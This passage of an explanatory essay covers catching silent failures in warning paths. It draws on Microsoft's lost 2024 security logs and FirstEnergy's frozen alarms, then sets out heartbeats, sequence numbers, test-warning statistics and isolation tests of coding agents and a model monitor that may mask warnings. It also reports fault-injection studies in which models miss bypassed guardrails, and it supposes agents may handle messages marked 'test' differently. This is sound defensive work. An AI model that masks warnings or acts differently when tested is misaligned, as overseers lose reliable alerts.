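In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs, which is harder to notice than a complete failure like that of FirstEnergy's alarms. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes the company's explanation that some of its internal monitoring agents began to malfunction on 2 September while uploading log data. These agents are ordinary programs that forward data, not AI agents. Microsoft's fix for another bug, in the service that collects the logs, had triggered the fault.

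The affected records included sign-ins to Microsoft Entra, which manages users' identities, and security alerts in Microsoft Sentinel. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. About two weeks later it introduced a partly effective workaround that periodically restarted the agents or their servers. Microsoft could not recover some of the data. Business Insider quotes a notice to customers that dates the loss to 2–19 September, but SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* reports that it continued until early October.

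According to the notice, the fault did not affect the uptime of any service, so checking whether the services were running would not have revealed it. Business Insider reports no evidence of cyberattacks stemming from the incident, but this is weaker reassurance than usual because the missing entries could have contained traces of an attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Microsoft said it had told all affected customers about the gap, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing.

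### Regular signals, numbered messages and counts

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals, so that another program can raise an alarm when the messages stop. If the shop's scanner sends one every minute and the alarm sounds after three misses in a row, the engineer learns of a failure within about four minutes. Waiting for three misses prevents most false alarms. If the network randomly loses 1 per cent of heartbeats, an alarm that sounded after every miss would go off about 14 times a day, compared with about once in two years for one that waited for three in a row.

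A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it still works. After the restart, FirstEnergy's alarm program was running but not processing anything, and a heartbeat from the server would still have looked healthy. The scanner should therefore send its heartbeat only after it has found the dummy password in a small test file. The heartbeat should also reach the queue by the same route as a warning, and the program that waits for it should run on a different machine.

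If a path loses one message in twenty, as a partial fault like Microsoft's might, three heartbeats in a row will rarely go missing, but sequence numbers can reveal the loss. The scanner numbers its warnings, and a program at the other end looks for gaps. If warnings 41, 42 and 45 arrive, 43 and 44 are either late or lost, so the program waits a few seconds and raises an alarm if they still haven't arrived. The scanner has to assign the numbers itself, because a warning lost on the way to the log server would never get a number if the server assigned them. If each heartbeat also includes the last number the scanner used, the program can find a gap without waiting for the next warning.

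Counting the warnings at each stage shows where they are lost. Suppose the scanner sends 200 warnings in a day, the log server stores 200, and the sorting program reads 194. The sorting program puts 180 in the queue, merges nine and withholds five under a silence, which accounts for all 194. The other six were lost between the server and the sorting program.

Totals can agree even when warnings are missing. If the server loses three warnings and stores three others twice, it still has 200, so the company should compare individual messages too. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does most of the necessary recording for AI agents. It records each message's identifier and a short code calculated from the content, both when one agent sends the message and when another receives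 it. A message with a sending record but no receiving record is missing, and one whose code has changed was altered on the way.

Some programs report when they lose data. Dynatrace, a monitoring company, lists several events that its log software issues when this happens, including one for network trouble. A report sent over the same network may also be lost, so the program should save it to disk and resend it until it gets a reply.

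### A second path that people will believe

A second path for warnings can reveal that the first has failed, as long as it doesn't rely on the first. At FirstEnergy, the second path was the telephone. Operators took calls from neighbouring companies, MISO, a nuclear plant and their own field staff, all describing trouble on the lines. The callers were right, but the operators discounted what they heard after comparing it with screens and alarms that they trusted.

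A company can prevent this by deciding beforehand to treat any mismatch between two paths as a warning. Suppose the scanner also sends the numbers of its latest warnings to the engineer's phone through another provider. If the phone lists warning 45 and the queue doesn't, the engineer knows that the queue has a fault, without judging whether warning 45 is important.

### How many test warnings are enough

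A test warning can check the whole path, including the person at the end. For example, someone can put a dummy password in a file due for release, then record whether the scanner finds it, whether the warning reaches the queue, and whether the engineer acts before 17:00.

A handful of successful tests proves little. If the path loses each warning with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n test warnings all arrive is

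(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the company wants to support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the loss rate is below 1 per cent. It needs enough tests that a path losing 1 per cent would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The company therefore needs to send 299 test warnings, and every one must arrive. If it allows for one loss, it needs to send 473. To support a claim that the loss rate is below 0.1 per cent, it needs to send 2,995 without a loss.

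| True loss rate | Chance that all 299 test warnings arrive |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A path that loses 0.5 per cent of warnings meets the company's target, but would fail this test about four times in five. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for the cause, but it does not prove that the loss rate is above 1 per cent.

Running 299 tests takes almost ten months at one a day and less than two weeks at one an hour, but 24 tests a day would fill nearly half of a 50-place review queue. A program could remove most test warnings once they reach the queue and leave a few for the engineer. The results would show precisely how often the software loses warnings and roughly how often the engineer misses them.

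The calculation assumes that losses are independent and conditions stay the same. Real losses come in clusters, because a full disk or an expired key stops every warning for hours. Sending 299 test warnings in one quiet minute shows only that the path worked in that minute. Spreading them over several weeks, with extra tests during busy periods, gives a better estimate.

Test warnings may also be more likely to get through than real ones. They are usually short and correctly formatted, and engineers tend to send them one at a time on ordinary days, whereas real warnings might come in bursts from an overloaded machine. Someone may have exempted test warnings from filters, and the reader may be expecting them. A test that writes a finished warning directly into the log skips the scanner. An AI agent might also relay a message marked "test" more faithfully than a vague worry about payments.

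The company can reduce these differences by copying the wording of old warnings, choosing the test times at random, and hiding the list of tests from the engineer and the agents until someone has responded. Each test should begin with a planted problem instead of a ready-made message. The dummy password must not give access to anything, and whoever runs the test must be able to stop the response before it delays a real release.

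### Testing for interference itself

To find out which component is stopping warnings, engineers can run a copy of the shop with and without each component's effects on the warning path. Suppose six components might interfere with the scanner's warnings: the three coding agents, the coordinating agent, the model monitor and the sorting program. The engineers plant 100 dummy passwords and count how many get a response before the deadline. They then repeat the run six times, isolating a different component each time. They isolate an agent or the monitor by giving it its own log, connection and machine, and the sorting program by letting the scanner's warnings bypass it.

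Next they isolate the components in pairs. Six components form 15 pairs. Adding the original arrangement and the six with a single component isolated gives 22 arrangements, or 44 runs if they test each one under both normal load and overload. The results for one pair might look like this.

| Isolated components | Timely responses to 100 problems, normal load | Timely responses to 100 problems, overload |
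|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 40 |
| Test agent | 98 | 43 |
| Model monitor | 97 | 42 |
| Test agent and model monitor | 98 | 91 |

Under normal load, the engineers would find nothing. Under overload, isolating either component barely helps, while isolating both raises the number of responses from 40 to 91. If R is the number of timely responses, the part of this gain that depends on isolating both A and B is

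R(both isolated) − R(A isolated) − R(B isolated) + R(neither isolated),

which here is 91 − 43 − 42 + 40 = 46. This is the flooding case from the beginning, and a test that isolated one component at a time would have cleared both of them.

Small differences in such a table mean little. If about 40 of the 100 planted problems in each run get a response, two identical arrangements can differ by 13 responses by chance. The engineers also make 42 comparisons with the original arrangement, so about two would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. They should repeat the largest differences with new planted problems before changing the system.

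Forty-four runs would require 4,400 responses if every warning arrived, far too many for one engineer. A program that opens items at the engineer's usual speed can replace the engineer when the problem is flooding or delay. The program can't show whether a person would recognise a masked warning, so the company needs people for a few of the runs.

Engineers already use a related method called chaos engineering. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes it as injecting faults into a live system and observing the effects. The paper gives the example of Netflix's ChaosMonkey, which shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. Chaos engineering tests whether a system can manage without a component, whereas a test for interference checks whether isolating a component improves the response. Isolating components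 in a copy of the shop is safer than switching off monitors in the live one.

An experimenter also has to check that each planted problem had a fair chance to cause a response. *SSCBench* (2026), which covers 1,191 runs with injected faults, makes a similar point, that an agent relied on a false fact despite contrary evidence only if it could see that evidence before it first used the fact. In the shop, a run should not count as a lost warning if the feature agent deleted the dummy password before the scanner opened the file.

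### Injecting faults into teams of AI agents

Researchers began to test multi-agent AI systems in this way in 2025 and 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest study described here, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which used 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents in more than 29,000 runs. They dropped, delayed, replayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, and compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task. They excluded 318 of the 16,200 planned cases in the main experiment because the run never reached the point where the fault should have occurred.

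Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent were silent, meaning that the run continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was zero when a message carrying evidence disappeared entirely, but 76.2 per cent when only part of the content arrived. An incomplete message still has a sequence number and counts as received, so the receiver also needs to check that all the required fields are present.

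The failure rate is high partly because of how Zhou and colleagues defined success. On some tasks, an answer had to be correct and also rest on evidence that had actually arrived. In one run, the agent checking the work accepted a message even though three fields of evidence were missing, and the run counted as a failure although the final answer was correct. This standard is sensible for a monitor, because nobody should trust its verdict if its evidence is incomplete. However, someone who only used the answers would notice fewer failures than the rate suggests.

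In the experiment, giving evidence a second route to the deciding agent helped more faulty runs succeed, but nearly all the benefit came when the fault occurred after the routes had separated. About 3 per cent of faulty runs succeeded in the two arrangements with only one route. The third arrangement added a direct link from the agent that gathered the evidence to the one that made the decision, and 53 per cent succeeded. When the fault occurred before the routes separated, both carried the same damage, and the extra link changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

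Fetching the evidence again had the same limitation. With a single route, checking the evidence and repeating failed steps rescued all 18 runs in which the fault affected only the first delivery, but none of the 18 in which it also affected the replacement deliveries. For the shop, resending a lost warning over the same broken connection would not help, and neither would a second copy of a warning that was already wrong.

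People who know that a run has gone wrong may also not know why. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent systems, then removed the labels from the records and asked five language models to identify each fault. The best model's first guess was right 24.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for random guessing. When the fault was a failed tool, that model's top three guesses included it in 24 of 25 cases. When the fault was a bypassed guardrail, a safety check that had let through a request it should have blocked, no model's top three included it in more than one of 25 cases. In these cases the models usually answered that nothing was wrong, because the record contained an ordinary "pass".

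The models came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so stronger models may do better. A simple program might also beat them on some faults. The best model recognised only two of 25 cases in which an agent repeated the same tool call. Zhang and colleagues had confirmed that each of those records contained at least three identical calls, so a program that counted them would find all 25, although it might also flag harmless repetition.

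Delaying one message can hold up a system for longer than the delay itself. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in each run of ChatDev, a team of AI agents that writes software. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few slow runs account for much of the average. Some of the extra time may also be ordinary variation, because language models take different amounts of time on the same task. In a two-agent demonstration, the same delay added only about 1.3 seconds. A company with a strict deadline for warnings should measure the delay in its own system, and look at the slowest runs as well as the average.

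None of these experiments planted a warning and measured whether someone acted on it in time. They show that messages between agents can fail without a visible sign, but a company would still have to test its own system with and without each component to find out which ones interfere.

### Who watches the last watcher

Every check in this section is another program that can fail silently, so it may need a check of its own. The last check can be a device that is simple and independent enough for people to trust. For the shop, this could be a timer on a separate machine, with its own power and phone connection, that calls the engineer if it receives no heartbeat from the monitoring system for three minutes. The timer reads no logs and applies no filters, so an engineer can test everything it does in a few minutes.

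The timer can also fail, but the monitoring system can check for its replies and queue a warning if they stop. A failure then goes unnoticed only while both are down. If each is down 0.1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both will be down for about half a minute a year.

A timer can detect that messages have stopped, but not that they are wrong. After the servers failed in FirstEnergy's control room, some of the paper charts kept scrolling while the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. There is no sign that anyone noticed. A timer that only waited for a signal would have counted that line as one. A timer can catch a frozen program by sending a new random number each time and requiring the scanner to find it in a test file. This check would still miss a scanner that finds the number but has stopped recognising passwords, or a guardrail that passes everything.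 Only planted problems with known answers can expose those faults, and they cover only the kinds of problem that someone thought to plant.
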